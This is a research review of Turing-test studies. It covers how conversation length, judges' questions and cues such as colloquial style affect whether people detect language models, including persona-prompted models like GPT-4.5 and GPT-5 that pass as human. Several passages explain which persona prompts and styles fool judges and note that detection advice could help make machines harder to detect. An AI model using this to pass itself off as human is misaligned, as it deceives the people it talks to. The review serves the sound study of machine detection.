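Nobody appears to have published such a test of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, although researchers have tested these models as judges. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-generated documents and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 written by people. That skill might help a model remove signs of machine writing from its own messages, but researchers would have to test the model as a witness to find out.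 GPT-5's 59% is lower than GPT-4.5's 73%, although the games were longer and the judges different, so there is no reason to assume that each new model will be more convincing than the last.

In a related recent study, Zhao and colleagues had people judge written answers by GPT-5, but the judges could not talk to the model. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken dialogue, human judges were right 73% of the time, so AI systems that talk aloud seem easier to detect than the best typed personas.

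Imitating one particular person is a harder task. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a language-model system from ten years of one author's private messages and asked that author's friends and colleagues to tell the two apart. The judges identified the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. In another ten rounds, the author was absent and the system competed with a friend who was also imitating the author. The judges took the system for the author in seven of these. With so few rounds, neither result differs significantly from chance, and even judges who could spot the system four times out of five might have scored only 13 out of 20.

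## Does a longer conversation expose the machine?

Most of the games in which people have taken language models for human lasted five minutes or less, and Temtsin and colleagues suspect that these short time limits explain why some models have passed. In their experiment at the University of Canterbury, judges could take as long as they liked, and they identified the machine in all but one game. Jones and Bergen concluded otherwise after repeating their three-party test with 15-minute games, because the models still won more than half the time.

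### What extra time could do

A longer conversation gives the judge more replies to assess and time for follow-up questions. It also gives the machine more chances to contradict itself. Temtsin and colleagues add that people under time pressure may use simpler strategies, and that a machine can use up a fixed period with long replies, so the judge can ask fewer questions.

Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how large the benefit might be. Suppose that each reply gives the judge a fresh impression of how human the witness is, that these impressions are independent, and that the judge averages them. Then sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of replies:

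d' after n replies = d' after one reply × √n

Three times as many replies would multiply d' by about 1.7, raising GPT-4's 2024 figure from 0.34 to 0.59. Even on these generous assumptions, judge accuracy in a three-party test would rise only from about 60% to 66%.

Real replies are not independent. A witness who writes casually in the first message probably does so in the tenth, so the tenth adds little information. The formula also implies that when judges misread the evidence, extra time makes them surer of the wrong answer. If they think slang is a sign of a person and the machine uses more slang than the person does, d' is negative, and more replies make it more negative.

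### Two minutes

*Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes the shortest and by far the largest of the recent tests, an online game made by the Israeli company AI21 Labs. In its first month, more than 1.5 million people played it and made over 10 million guesses. Each player chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot, then guessed which it was. Messages were limited to 100 characters, players had 20 seconds to write and send each one, and nobody could send two in a row. A chat usually contained four or five messages from each side.

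Players were right 60% of the time about bots, 73% of the time about people and 68% of the time overall. Jannai and colleagues compare the overall figure with Turing's forecast that judges would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. But Turing's forecast was for a three-party game, in which the judge compares a machine with a person. In this game, players judged people to be human 73% of the time and bots 40% of the time, which gives a sensitivity (d') of about 0.87. A judge with this sensitivity would pick the person in about 73% of three-party games, so the bots would have fallen slightly short of the forecast.

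A d' of 0.87 is more than twice the figure for GPT-4 in the five-minute study of 2024, so players with two minutes separated humans from machines better than judges with five. This is no reason to think that less time helps, because the studies differed in other ways. AI21 used several language models and gave them many characters, including Moses, who tried to recruit players for a journey to the promised land. Some of these bots must have been much easier to spot than a model with a carefully chosen persona. Players also had a chance to improve, because they could play as often as they liked and saw a running count of their correct guesses.

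The human partners also differed. Many players pretended to be bots for fun, and "As an AI language model" was among the most common phrases in human messages. When these jokes fooled their partners, they lowered the pass rate for humans and therefore d'.

### From five minutes to fifteen

The 15-minute repeat of Jones and Bergen's five-minute test comes closest to a direct comparison of two conversation lengths. They recruited 205 new participants from Prolific, who played 396 games. Every game lasted the full 15 minutes, whereas judges in the five-minute games could give their verdict early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it, with the same persona prompt. LLaMa-3.1-405B and ELIZA took part in both experiments.

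The table gives win rates for Prolific participants only, because no students took part in the longer games.

| Machine | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 76% (111 of 147) | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% (89 of 150) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 65% (90 of 139) | 56% (84 of 151) |
| ELIZA | 27% (20 of 73) | 17% (16 of 95) |

Jones and Bergen conclude that time pressure did not produce their original findings. They are right about passing, since judges with 15 minutes still did no better than chance against either language model. But the two machines in both experiments, LLaMa and ELIZA, did worse in the longer games, by 9 and 11 points. Neither fall is convincing alone, since chance would produce one that large about one time in ten. Together they are stronger evidence (p is about 0.02), and they suggest that extra time helped the judges a little.

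Temtsin and colleagues point out that the experiment does not show whether GPT-5 won less often than GPT-4.5 because it is a different model or because the games were longer. They also note that judges' accuracy was closer to 50% in the longer games, and ask whether it would rise further if the games went on. The same question applies to LLaMa, against which judges' accuracy rose from 35% to 44%. At 15 minutes, though, judges were still doing worse against LLaMa than the 50% expected from guessing.

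The square-root formula fits the ELIZA results very well. Conversations in the longer games had a median of 22 messages instead of 8, so d' should have risen by a factor of about 1.7 and judge accuracy from 73% to 84%. Accuracy actually rose to 83%. For LLaMa, the formula predicts that judges would be misled even more often, with the machine winning about 74% of its games, but it won only 56%. If this difference is real, the later messages gave judges a different kind of evidence from the early ones. The casual style may have stopped misleading judges, or the model may have become less convincing as the conversation went on.

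The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of time, because Jones and Bergen ran the longer games later, with different people, who may have had more experience of AI by then. Each participant also judged two games instead of four.

Within each experiment, judges were not clearly more accurate in conversations that lasted longer or had more messages. In the five-minute games, accuracy was slightly higher in longer games overall, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Accuracy rose with duration against LLaMa and fell with duration against ELIZA. Both trends were statistically significant, but neither was when Jones and Bergen counted messages instead of minutes. They ran the analysis separately for several machines, so one or two such results could be due to chance. In the 15-minute games, which all lasted equally long, the number of messages had no detectable effect on accuracy.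 But that number mostly depends on how quickly people read and type, and ten brief messages may contain no more evidence than five long ones.

### Seven minutes, and a contest that kept changing its limit

In an experiment published in 2025, Restrepo Echavarría ran ten games against ChatGPT-4 with a seven-minute limit, and judges identified the machine in nine. The contrast with the five-minute results may be less sharp than it looks, because a true accuracy anywhere from about 60% to 98% could plausibly produce nine correct verdicts out of ten. Temtsin and colleagues describe Restrepo Echavarría's conclusion as a 0.98% probability that ChatGPT-4 passes the test. That figure is actually the probability that ten judges who guess will give exactly nine correct answers. It shows that these judges were probably not guessing, but it is not the probability that the model can pass.

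*ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (Giunti, 2025) challenges the conclusion that the model fails. Temtsin and colleagues add that the published account does not specify whether the judges talked to the two witnesses at the same time or one after the other. If the seven minutes covered both conversations, each witness had about three and a half minutes, only one minute more than in a five-minute three-party game. The judges also said they recognised the machine because it answered more intelligently than the person. A judge can notice that in a single reply, so the model probably failed because it did not hide its knowledge. It might have failed just as badly in two minutes.

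Judges in the Loebner Prize had five minutes with each witness in 2003, more than 20 minutes with each pair from 2004 to 2007, five minutes with each pair in 2008 and 2009, and 25 minutes from 2010. No program won the silver medal, which required fooling half the judges, under any of these time limits. *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game* (Shah and Warwick, 2010) reports that no machine fooled 30% of the judges in the paired tests of 2008, when a judge who divided the time evenly had two and a half minutes for each witness. The best program that year, Elbot, fooled three of the twelve judges.

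These changes did not make a useful experiment because the programs, judges and human witnesses changed from year to year too. The programs were also weak, and most judges caught them even in the shortest games, so extra time could make little difference.

### Games without a time limit

The Canterbury experiment is the best evidence for the view that judges need more time. Temtsin and colleagues ran it in a laboratory instead of online. The judge sat in one room with two laptops, one for each witness, and the human witness sat in another room. Before the game, everyone practised with a dummy chatbot. The judge decided when to stop, then labelled one laptop "COMPUTER" and the other "HUMAN". Each person took part in only one game. The researchers excluded students and staff from computer science and philosophy from the games with a machine.

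Judges identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, but were right in only 16 of the 37 games in which a man imitated a woman. One sentence in the paper swaps these two results, but the abstract and tables support the figures given here. The median game with GPT-4-Turbo lasted 12 minutes.

Only four games ended within five minutes, and the judges were right in all four. A five-minute limit would therefore have cut almost every game short. Judges in the longer games might still have been right at that point, since someone who is fairly sure at five minutes may carry on to make certain or because they are enjoying the conversation. The experiment did not record what judges thought during the games.

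Unlimited time doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The games between a man and a woman lasted ten minutes longer on average than the games with a machine, but the judges still did no better than chance. The Finnish test had no time limit either, and its judges were at chance against GPT-5.2 after games of 30 to 100 minutes.

Temtsin and colleagues tested whether judges were more accurate in longer games by fitting a statistical model to all 74 games, with game type and duration as predictors of a correct verdict. Duration had no significant effect (p = 0.17), but the estimate was positive. If it is right, ten more minutes would multiply the odds of a correct verdict by between 1.3 and 2.5, a wide range because the paper rounds the estimate to a single digit. An effect of that size would matter in practice, but 74 games are too few to confirm it or rule it out. Nearly all the information comes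 from the games with a man and a woman, because only one verdict about the machine was wrong.

The effect of time is also hard to measure because judges could choose when to stop. Suppose that half of all games are easy, and the judge stops after five minutes and is right 90% of the time. In the other half, the judge would be right only 40% of the time after five minutes, but continues to 20 minutes and is then right 60% of the time. The results would show 90% accuracy for short games and 60% for long ones, so time would appear to do harm, even though it raised accuracy in the hard games by 20 points. Hard cases may have run longer at Canterbury in the same way, which would hide a benefit of time. The five-minute games in San Diego have the same weakness, because judges could end those early too. ELIZA's negative result there may have arisen because judges who spotted it stopped at once.

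### Why did the Canterbury judges do so well?

GPT-4-Turbo won 3% of its games without a time limit, and GPT-4.5 with a persona won 73% of its five-minute games. The time limit can explain only part of this gap, because the models had very different instructions.

The Canterbury prompt told the model to be a student at the university and to answer "in formal language" in up to two sentences, while making frequent grammatical errors, leaving out needless punctuation and asking few questions. Combining formal replies with deliberate mistakes is odd, and the opposite of the relaxed style that worked for GPT-4.5. The prompt contained no recent news and nothing about the campus beyond the university's name, although the judges came from the same university and could ask about it. Jones and Bergen gave their models both kinds of facts.

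The model was also told to wait before each answer, as a person would. A language model can't do this by itself, because the software decides when a reply appears on the judge's screen. Temtsin and colleagues do not mention a delay in their software. If there was none, judges may have recognized the machine by how fast it replied.

A fairer comparison is with GPT-4o without a persona, which won 9 of its 54 five-minute games against students in San Diego, or 17%. That reduces the gap that time might explain from 70 points to 14, and the formal language, the missing facts and the more attentive laboratory setting could account for some of those 14.

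| Test | Time | Machine | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jannai and colleagues | 2 minutes, one witness | Several models with personas | 60% about bots, 73% about people |
| Jones and Bergen | Up to 5 minutes, two witnesses | GPT-4.5 with persona | 27% |
| Restrepo Echavarría | 7 minutes | ChatGPT-4 | 90% |
| Jones and Bergen | 15 minutes, two witnesses | GPT-5 with persona | 41% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | No limit, 14 minutes on average | GPT-4-Turbo, formal style | 97% |
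| Segersven and Henttonen | No limit, 30 to 100 minutes | GPT-5.2, persona by the model | 52% |

In these tests, judges' accuracy is more closely related to how the model was prompted than to the length of the conversation, and it does not rise steadily with time. Judges did badly at identifying models with a well-designed casual persona, whether they had five minutes or more than half an hour, and did very well when a model wrote formally or showed how much it knew.

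### Counting replies instead of minutes

The length of a test in minutes is a poor measure of how much evidence a judge has. The five-minute three-party games had a median of eight messages, or about four replies from each witness. Players of *Human or Not?* received about as many, four or five, in two minutes, because they had only one partner and 20 seconds for each message, though the messages were shorter. In the 15-minute games, judges received about 11 replies from each witness.

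Some researchers fix the number of messages instead, so a slow typist provides as much evidence as a fast one. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) used conversations of exactly 24 messages, 12 from each side. One of the investigators passed the messages between the two sides by hand and asked the participants to reply quickly, so that a conversation took no more than eight to ten minutes.

Wu, Wu and Zhao (2024) compared conversations of different lengths in *X-TURING*. They gave three language models 100 turns of a real person's chat history and told them to imitate that person. A turn is one or more messages from one side and the other side's reply. The models then chatted with another person on 25 topics. Transcript judges, 236 volunteers, read each conversation beside one between two people on the same topic and had to say which was which. The figures below are win rates, which Wu and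 colleagues call pass rates.

| Machine | 3 turns | 10 turns | "110 turns" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 39% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 52% | 32% | 7% |
| Qwen-110B | 46% | 23% | 1% |

(The paper prints 44.6% for Qwen after three turns, but this is lower than both of the figures it averages, which give about 46%.)

For the 110-turn conversations in the last column, the model first wrote 100 turns by itself, playing both the person it was imitating and that person's partner, and then chatted with a real human for ten more. The judges saw only these last ten turns, as many as in the middle column, so the fall from 39% to 13% can't come from their having more to read. It shows that the model's imitation became worse after it had produced a long stretch of text.

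This method probably exaggerates how much a model would decline in a real conversation. The model added everything it wrote to the chat history it was copying, so it increasingly imitated its own text. A human partner would have supplied half of the text and might have kept the model closer to a natural style. But a human judge could ask about something from an hour earlier, which the model's invented partner had no reason to do.

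The comparison between three turns and ten is more useful, because the judges did have more to read while the models, the instructions and the type of judge stayed the same. Win rates fell by 13 points for GPT-4, 20 for Claude and 23 for Qwen. Conversations lengthened by a similar amount between Jones and Bergen's two experiments, from four replies to 11, and LLaMa lost 9 points and ELIZA 11.

Some of the fall in win rates that Wu and colleagues found may again come from changes in the machine. When each side could send only one message at a time, Claude's messages were on average two words longer than the real person's in the three-turn conversations and 12 words longer in the ten-turn ones, and its win rate dropped from 52% to 19%. Any one of the longer messages might have made a judge suspicious. When both sides could send several messages in a row, the length of GPT-4's messages hardly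 changed, yet its win rate still fell from 49% to 38%. This result fits better with the idea that judges benefit from having more text, though it comes from only 15 topics.

### How to test the effect of time

An experiment on the effect of length would use one model with one prompt, draw all the judges and human witnesses from the same group, and randomly assign each game a length, such as 4, 12 or 36 replies from each witness. Judges would have to continue to the end, because if they could stop early, the longer games would include more of the hard cases. ELIZA should be included at every length to check whether judges still pay attention after half an hour.

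The experimenter would also have to decide whether to tell judges the length in advance. Judges who know they have only four questions may ask their best ones first, while judges who expect 36 may begin with small talk. Keeping the length secret would separate the effect of having more replies from the effect of planning, but planning matters for a test with a published time limit.

Such an experiment needs more games than most of those above. It needs about 390 games at each of two lengths to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in win rates near 50%. Jones and Bergen had 139 five-minute and 151 fifteen-minute games with LLaMa on Prolific, which gave them only about a 40% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

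Researchers can use fewer resources by asking each judge for a provisional verdict at fixed points in one long game. The Finnish test already had judges assess the witnesses after each question. This allows each judge's earlier and later verdicts to be compared, but a judge who has committed to an answer may defend it instead of considering later replies with an open mind. Comparing these judges with a second group that gives only a final verdict would show whether this happens.

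Judges who read transcripts could help separate the two explanations for a machine's decline. One group would read the first ten turns of a long conversation, another the last ten, and a third all of it. If the last ten turns are easier to judge than the first ten, the machine has become less convincing. If they are equally hard but the whole conversation is easier, having more text helps the judges. The same groups should also read the human witnesses' conversations, because people change over a long game too, and a bored person who starts sending one-word answers can make the machine look better.

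Temtsin and colleagues suggest allowing about 23 minutes for a game with a machine, long enough for 90% of such games in their study, and at least 44 minutes for a game between a man and a woman. These figures are meant for scheduling rooms and participants, not as time limits for judges. Jones and Bergen propose games of an hour or several hours to better estimate how well a model could keep up a long-running deception. A romance fraud can go on for weeks, while the Finnish games, the longest discussed here, lasted less than two hours.

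## Which questions and cues separate machines from people?

A question helps a judge only if people and machines answer it differently, however long the conversation lasts. The judge also has to notice what in the answer shows the difference. For example, a judge might overlook a revealing childhood memory in a witness's reply and base the verdict on a missing comma.

### What judges ask

Jones and Bergen classified what judges did in their five-minute three-party games, giving a game more than one label if the judge tried more than one approach. Judges made small talk in 61% of games, for example about the witness's job or day. They asked about social and emotional matters, such as opinions, feelings, humour and experiences, in 50%. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19%, and tested its awareness of its situation, such as the weather or the game's interface, in 13%. Only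 12% of games included a test of knowledge or reasoning.

Turing imagined judges who set sums and chess problems and asked for a sonnet. Jones and Bergen suggest that people now see social intelligence as the hardest thing for a machine to imitate, because computers have become so good at logic and arithmetic. The two earlier studies from San Diego fit this idea. The share for knowledge and reasoning fell from 23% in the 783 games that *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* sampled in 2023 to 13% in 2024, while the share for small talk rose from 27% to 36%. Small talk rose further, to 61%, in the three-party games, perhaps partly because a judge with two witnesses has two conversations to start.

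Judges also cite manner more than knowledge when they explain their verdicts. In the 2024 study by Jones and colleagues, 43% of reasons concerned linguistic style, such as spelling, grammar and tone, and 10% concerned knowledge or reasoning. In the three-party games, 27% of reasons concerned style and 23% the flow of the conversation. Many judges could give only a gut feeling.

### Which questions went with correct verdicts?

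All three studies compared judges' accuracy across the strategies they had used.

| Study | Judges were most accurate when they | Judges were least accurate when they |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 public test | wrote in a language other than English, or tested humour or human experience | asked about opinions, daily activities or the weather |
| 2024 two-party study | accused the witness of being an AI (80%), or asked about logic and maths (78%) or human experience (75%) | – |
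| Three-party study | said something strange, or tried to override the model's instructions | asked about the weather or human experience |

Questions about human experience went from among the best for telling machines from people to among the worst. Jones and Bergen point out that models train on a lot of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so it may be easy for them to imitate what people say about such things.

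The change may also have a simpler explanation. Always answering "machine" would have given 75% accuracy in 2024, so accuracies of 75% and 78% are less impressive than they look beside the overall 60%. A question that only made judges more suspicious would therefore have raised their accuracy, which it could not do in a three-party game.

The 2024 percentages also come from few games. Judges asked about knowledge or reasoning of any kind in roughly 52 games. Even if all 52 had involved logic or maths, the 95% confidence interval around the 78% figure would run from about 65% to 87%.

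The successful strategies in the three-party games were also rare. Jones and Bergen offer two explanations for why strange messages and attempts to override instructions worked. Such messages may take a model outside the kinds of conversation it usually handles, or skilled judges may simply be the ones who think of them. The first explanation fits Weintraub's remark that he would have exposed his own 1991 program by typing gibberish.

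### Did the question help, or did the suspicion come first?

The 80% accuracy of judges who accused the witness shows how misleading these comparisons can be, because a judge may already have spotted the machine before accusing it. If a machine makes an obvious mistake in 40 games out of 100, the judge might spot it every time and type "you're a bot" before giving the verdict in 20 of those games. Every judge who made an accusation would then be right, but the accusation wouldn't have helped. Jones and colleagues give the same warning. ELIZA probably adds to the problem, since its odd replies invite accusations and judges caught it in 78% of its games anyway.

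Other strategies may have benefited in the same way. A judge who already suspects a machine may set it a logic problem to make sure, while one who is enjoying the chat carries on with small talk.

Differences in skill between judges also make it hard to tell which questions work. In the three-party study, the students asked more questions about logic and maths, and the Prolific participants asked more about emotions and taboo subjects. The students were more accurate overall and with every strategy except one, so their choice of questions alone does not seem to explain their advantage. Jones and Bergen think the students may have relied on what people at one university share, such as current slang and the places to eat lunch on campus. Even so, the students chose GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over a fellow student in 69% of its games.

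Knowing about language models has not reliably helped judges tell machines from people. In the 2023 test, judges who reported some knowledge of language models were more accurate than those who reported none, but neither the 2024 study nor the three-party study found such an effect.

Classifying strategies also involves some guesswork. In 2024 two people labelled the games and agreed on about two thirds of the labels for strategies and half of those for reasons.

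Judges in the San Diego studies and in the Finnish test against GPT-5.2 chose their own questions. Jones and colleagues call their data "purely correlational" and suggest telling judges which techniques to use. A better experiment would randomly assign judges to make small talk or pose logic problems, using the same machine and prompt for both groups. With about 100 three-party games in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference in accuracy. The analysis should include judges who ignored their instructions, because those who followed them may be more attentive.

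### The Finnish test, question by question

The Finnish test can't show what effect a question has either, but it shows in much more detail how judges go wrong. Segersven and Henttonen asked their 36 judges for an assessment after every question as well as at the end. Each participant was both a judge and a witness. Each questioned the next person to have logged in, and the last questioned the first. After reading the two answers to a question, the judge chose the one they thought was human, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and wrote down a reason. The games produced 178 of these assessments, and the median judge asked five questions.

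To score them, Segersven and Henttonen used the *identification ratio*, a measure that sociologists developed for imitation games between groups of people:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

An assessment counts as undecided if the judge gave it the lowest confidence rating. The ratio is 1 if every assessment is correct, 0 if correct and incorrect ones are equally common, and −1 if every assessment is incorrect. If no assessments are undecided, a ratio of 0.2 means that 60% are correct.

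The ratio was (17 − 16) / 36, or 0.03, for the final verdicts and (66 − 70) / 178, or −0.02, for the assessments after single questions. GPT-5.2 passed under the researchers' preset rule, which required a final ratio not significantly different from zero.

They then sorted the 178 assessments by the judge's reasoning. A question about personal taste, for example, counted as linguistic if the judge based the decision on the grammar of the answers.

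| What the judge relied on | Assessments | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories, emotions, tastes and routines | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar and word choice | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known or presumed traits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Signs of a body and physical surroundings | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier parts of the conversation | 9 | −0.11 |

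Half of the judges began with language, which was the worst cue. Judges who relied on it were wrong about 20 more times than they were right. In the other 120 assessments, judges were right about 16 more times than they were wrong, or 0.13 per assessment. The overall result was therefore at chance level because one strongly misleading cue offset several weakly useful ones.

The evidence for the useful cues is much weaker than the evidence for the misleading one. The paper's significance tests compare each strategy with all the other assessments, including the linguistic ones, which lower the accuracy of the comparison group. Assessments based on signs of a personal self did better than the rest (p = 0.043), and the advantage for those based on presumed traits of language models fell just short of significance (p = 0.059). Neither group was clearly more accurate than chance. The two researchers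 also sorted the assessments independently, disagreed about 69 of the 178, and settled those by discussion.

One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their 10-year-old selves. The first would tell the child not to stress so much about what other people think, to remember that things don't always work out at once, and to do what they like even if it's a bit embarrassing. The second would tell the child to start exercising earlier, not to rush into choosing a career, and to invest in Bitcoin immediately after turning 18.

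The judge decided that the first witness was the human because of a missing comma and colloquial word forms such as *mee*, a casual spelling of the Finnish verb for "goes". Segersven and Henttonen use the exchange to show how colloquial language misled judges, which implies that GPT-5.2 wrote the first answer.

The question was reasonable, and the content of the answers gave the judge useful evidence. The first answer would suit almost anybody, while the second suggests a particular person's life. Bitcoin dates from 2009, so the advice makes most sense from someone who turned 18 after that, and the judge could have asked about it. This detail was better evidence than a comma, though not conclusive, because a model can also invent one like it.

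Of the 23 assessments that relied on colloquial Finnish, 15 were wrong and 6 undecided. When judges did decide, the answer they found colloquial nearly always came from the machine. These cases probably account for most of the errors in the linguistic group.

In earlier imitation games between people, language was consistently the most accurate sign of who was pretending. An outsider who pretends to belong to a group tends to make mistakes in its way of speaking, and members notice. The Finnish judges applied a similar rule to a language model, which does not make such mistakes. Most of them were probably familiar with language models, since 83% of the people who registered for the study used them at least once a month, but they did not expect one to write everyday Finnish.

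*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* reports an early sign of the same mistake. Judges in 2023 often gave an informal tone as their reason for calling a machine human, but rarely gave it for real people. They often mentioned a plausible life story when they correctly recognised a person, but rarely when a machine had fooled them. Judges also disagreed about how machines write, accusing witnesses of being too formal or too informal, too wordy or too brief, and of having grammar that was too good or unconvincingly bad.

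Judges' confidence did not match how well their cues worked. Finnish judges who had relied at least once on signs of a personal self were less confident in their final verdicts, although this approach worked better than looking at language.

### Does bodily experience give a machine away?

Questions about physical experience seem an obvious way to expose a language model, because it has no body. In the pilot study *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025), rock climbers asked any question they believed would distinguish ChatGPT-4 from a fellow climber. The model passed as a climber in several areas of conversation, but its lack of experience, especially bodily experience, revealed that it was a machine. According to Segersven and Henttonen, it could use the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

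This appears to conflict with the three-party study, in which questions about human experience did badly, and with the Finnish test, in which signs of a body led to as many wrong assessments as right ones. ChatGPT-4 was an older model, and the Finnish figure rests on only 14 assessments, but the judges' expertise may matter more. Almost everyone has read descriptions of falling in love, and a judge will accept many different accounts of it. A climber who has been frightened halfway up a rock face knows what people notice then and can tell when an account leaves it out.

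Judges in the 2023 public test also did well when they asked about specialised subjects, but for a different reason. They reasoned that a random stranger was unlikely to share their unusual interests, so a good answer pointed to a machine. Among climbers, a poor answer arouses suspicion, because every human witness can be expected to know about climbing.

The cognitive scientist Robert French placed much more weight on experience. In *Peeking Behind the Screen*, written long before today's language models, he argued that the Turing test is too hard for any machine that is not "a physical, social and behavioural carbon copy of ourselves". He based this on what he called *subcognitive* questions, which draw on associations that people pick up unconsciously from living in the world. For instance, a judge might ask how well an invented word would suit a breakfast cereal. The results with GPT-4.5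 and GPT-5.2 show that a machine can pass without being such a copy when judges ask what they like, but not that it would survive a series of well-chosen subcognitive questions. French later revised his view, after huge collections of text became available from which a machine could learn such associations.

### A test with one word

Most judges reveal their ideas about what separates people from machines only through the questions they ask. McCoy and Ullman (2018), in *A Minimal Turing Test*, asked about these ideas directly. They told 936 people to imagine standing before a judge with a smart robot. The person and the robot each had to give the judge one English word, and whichever the judge took for the robot would die.

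The participants came up with 428 different words. The most common was "love", which 134 people chose, followed by "compassion" (33), "human" (30) and "please" (25). Others chose words to do with religion, food, death or bodily functions.

McCoy and Ullman then divided the words into ten groups by meaning, took the most common word from each and showed pairs of them to 2,084 new participants, who had to say which word came from the human. Each person judged one pair. On average, 70% agreed on the answer, and the most convincing word of the ten was "poop". "Love" also did well, but otherwise a word's popularity in the first part of the study was a poor guide to how convincing it was. "Human" did badly despite being the third most common choice. McCoy and Ullman suggest that judges thought a person would avoid such an obvious word, since a robot could easily come up with it.

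People supplied all the words in both parts of the study, so no judge ever caught or missed a real machine. The experiment measures what people believe about machines, not whether those beliefs are true. McCoy and Ullman describe the strength of a word as a ratio:

strength = P(word | human) / P(word | machine)

The likelihood ratio for a word is the probability that a human would give it, divided by the probability that a machine would. A judge who reasons by Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds that the witness is human by this ratio. The same formula applies to any cue in a longer conversation, such as a spelling mistake, a joke or an admission of ignorance. The judge has to estimate both probabilities, and the one for machines changes with every new model and prompt.

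### Why useful questions go out of date

Suppose 60% of people write casually in a test but only 10% of machines do. Casual writing then has a strength of 6, and a judge who starts at even odds should be 86% sure that a casual witness is human. If a new prompt makes 60% of the machines write casually, the strength falls to 1 and the cue is useless. At 90%, the strength is 0.67 and casual writing becomes evidence of a machine, so a judge who still takes it as a sign of a human will do worse than one who guesses.

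Something like this probably happened in Finland, where only the machine had instructions to sound casual.

Prompt writers can also prepare for particular questions. At the start of the test in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, the software did not give the model its character's location or languages, and it gave all times in UTC. During the test, the experimenters added a city, a list of languages and local times, so the model could answer more of the judges' questions plausibly. They also kept updating its list of recent news. The 2024 prompt drew on an analysis of the 2023 games, so questions that exposed one version could help the researchers write the next.

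Other questions become less effective at separating machines from people as a side effect of model development. Developers improve models' arithmetic and their descriptions of feelings to make them more useful, not to help them pass as human.

A question should stay useful for longer if its answer depends on something the machine could not have copied. In another experiment by Müller, Brinkmann and colleagues, which they called a minimal Turing test, machine impostors avoided detection by imitating past interactions, according to a summary in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*. The researchers expect reciprocal interaction, in which each side responds to what the other has just done, to remain a powerful way of detecting bots. A judge could apply this idea by making up a rule or a private joke early in the conversation and returning to it later. It is less clear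 whether this would work against current language models, which can refer back to everything in a short chat. The few Finnish judges who relied on consistency with earlier answers did no better than chance.

Jones and Bergen suggest studying whether people can learn the strategies that were associated with accurate verdicts. Such training could help for a while, but people who write persona prompts can read the same advice and could use it to make machines harder to detect.

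## Do the texts not differ, or do judges miss the difference?

Zhao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why judges may fail to tell a machine from a person. In a *failure of encoding*, machine and human texts overlap so completely that no judge could do better than guess. In a *failure of readout*, the texts do differ, but the judge overlooks or misinterprets the difference.

A win rate of 50% could mean that the texts do not differ or that judges miss the difference. Training the judges or giving them software could help only in the second case.

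If a program can sort the texts correctly, they must differ. Failure to sort them is much weaker evidence that they are alike, because another program might use a feature that this one ignores. Hayes and Ford object to the Turing test on the same ground, that failing to find a difference does not show that there is none.

### Answers to short stories

Zhao and colleagues used the Strange Stories test, in which people read a short story about a lie, a joke or a misunderstanding and explain what a character thinks or why they act as they do. The researchers collected answers from people and from the OpenAI models GPT-4 and GPT-5. They kept only answers that earned full marks, so that judges could not identify a machine by its misreading of the story.

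Each of the 3,824 judges read one story and two answers to it, one by a human and one by a model. Half the judges had to find the human answer, and the other half the AI answer. There were 119 pairs with GPT-4 and 120 with GPT-5. The judges could not ask questions, and nobody had told the models to sound human, so the results apply to single written answers and not to conversations with a machine instructed to pass as human.

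To find out whether the answers differed, the researchers measured 12 features of each, including length, typing errors, punctuation and repetition. They then trained a simple statistical classifier to use these features to identify the human answer in each pair. It was right for 98% of the pairs with GPT-4 and 93% of those with GPT-5.

People did much worse, as the table shows. It gives sensitivity (d'), with the approximate corresponding accuracy in brackets. In the last two rows, each model judged answers from its own generation.

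| Judge | Task | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Find the AI answer | 1.36 (77%) | 0.77 (65%) |
| People | Find the human answer | 1.10 (72%) | 0.27 (55%) |
| GPT-4 or GPT-5 | Find the AI answer | 0.79 (65%) | 2.09 (90%) |
| GPT-4 or GPT-5 | Find the human answer | −1.11 (28%) | 2.01 (90%) |

These values of d' are about 1.4 times as large as they would be on the scale used above for the San Diego tests, because Zhao and colleagues do not adjust for choosing between two texts being easier than judging one. Their correction for perfect scores also limits each judge's d' to about 2.6, so GPT-5's values of about 2 are close to the maximum.

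People who tried to pick out the human answer when it was paired with one from GPT-5 did only slightly better than chance, although the answers contained enough evidence for a classifier to be right 93% of the time. Most of their errors therefore came from failing to notice or use that evidence.

Finding the AI answer and finding the human answer are logically the same task, since anyone who has found one has also found the other. Yet people were clearly better at finding the AI answer, especially with GPT-5. In a three-party Turing test, the judge has to pick the human, which was the harder task here.

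### Why people did worse with GPT-5

The human and AI answers had become more alike. On a scale comparable to d', the classifier's performance fell by about a third between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while people's sensitivity fell by 43% when they looked for the AI answer and by 75% when they looked for the human one. This suggests that people also became worse at using the differences that remained, but the comparison is rough because the classifier made only about two mistakes with GPT-4 and nine with GPT-5.

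GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than people's and had fewer typing errors. GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's and differed mainly in having more punctuation and fewer typing errors. The judges still relied on length, which had been the best cue for GPT-4 but was nearly useless for GPT-5.

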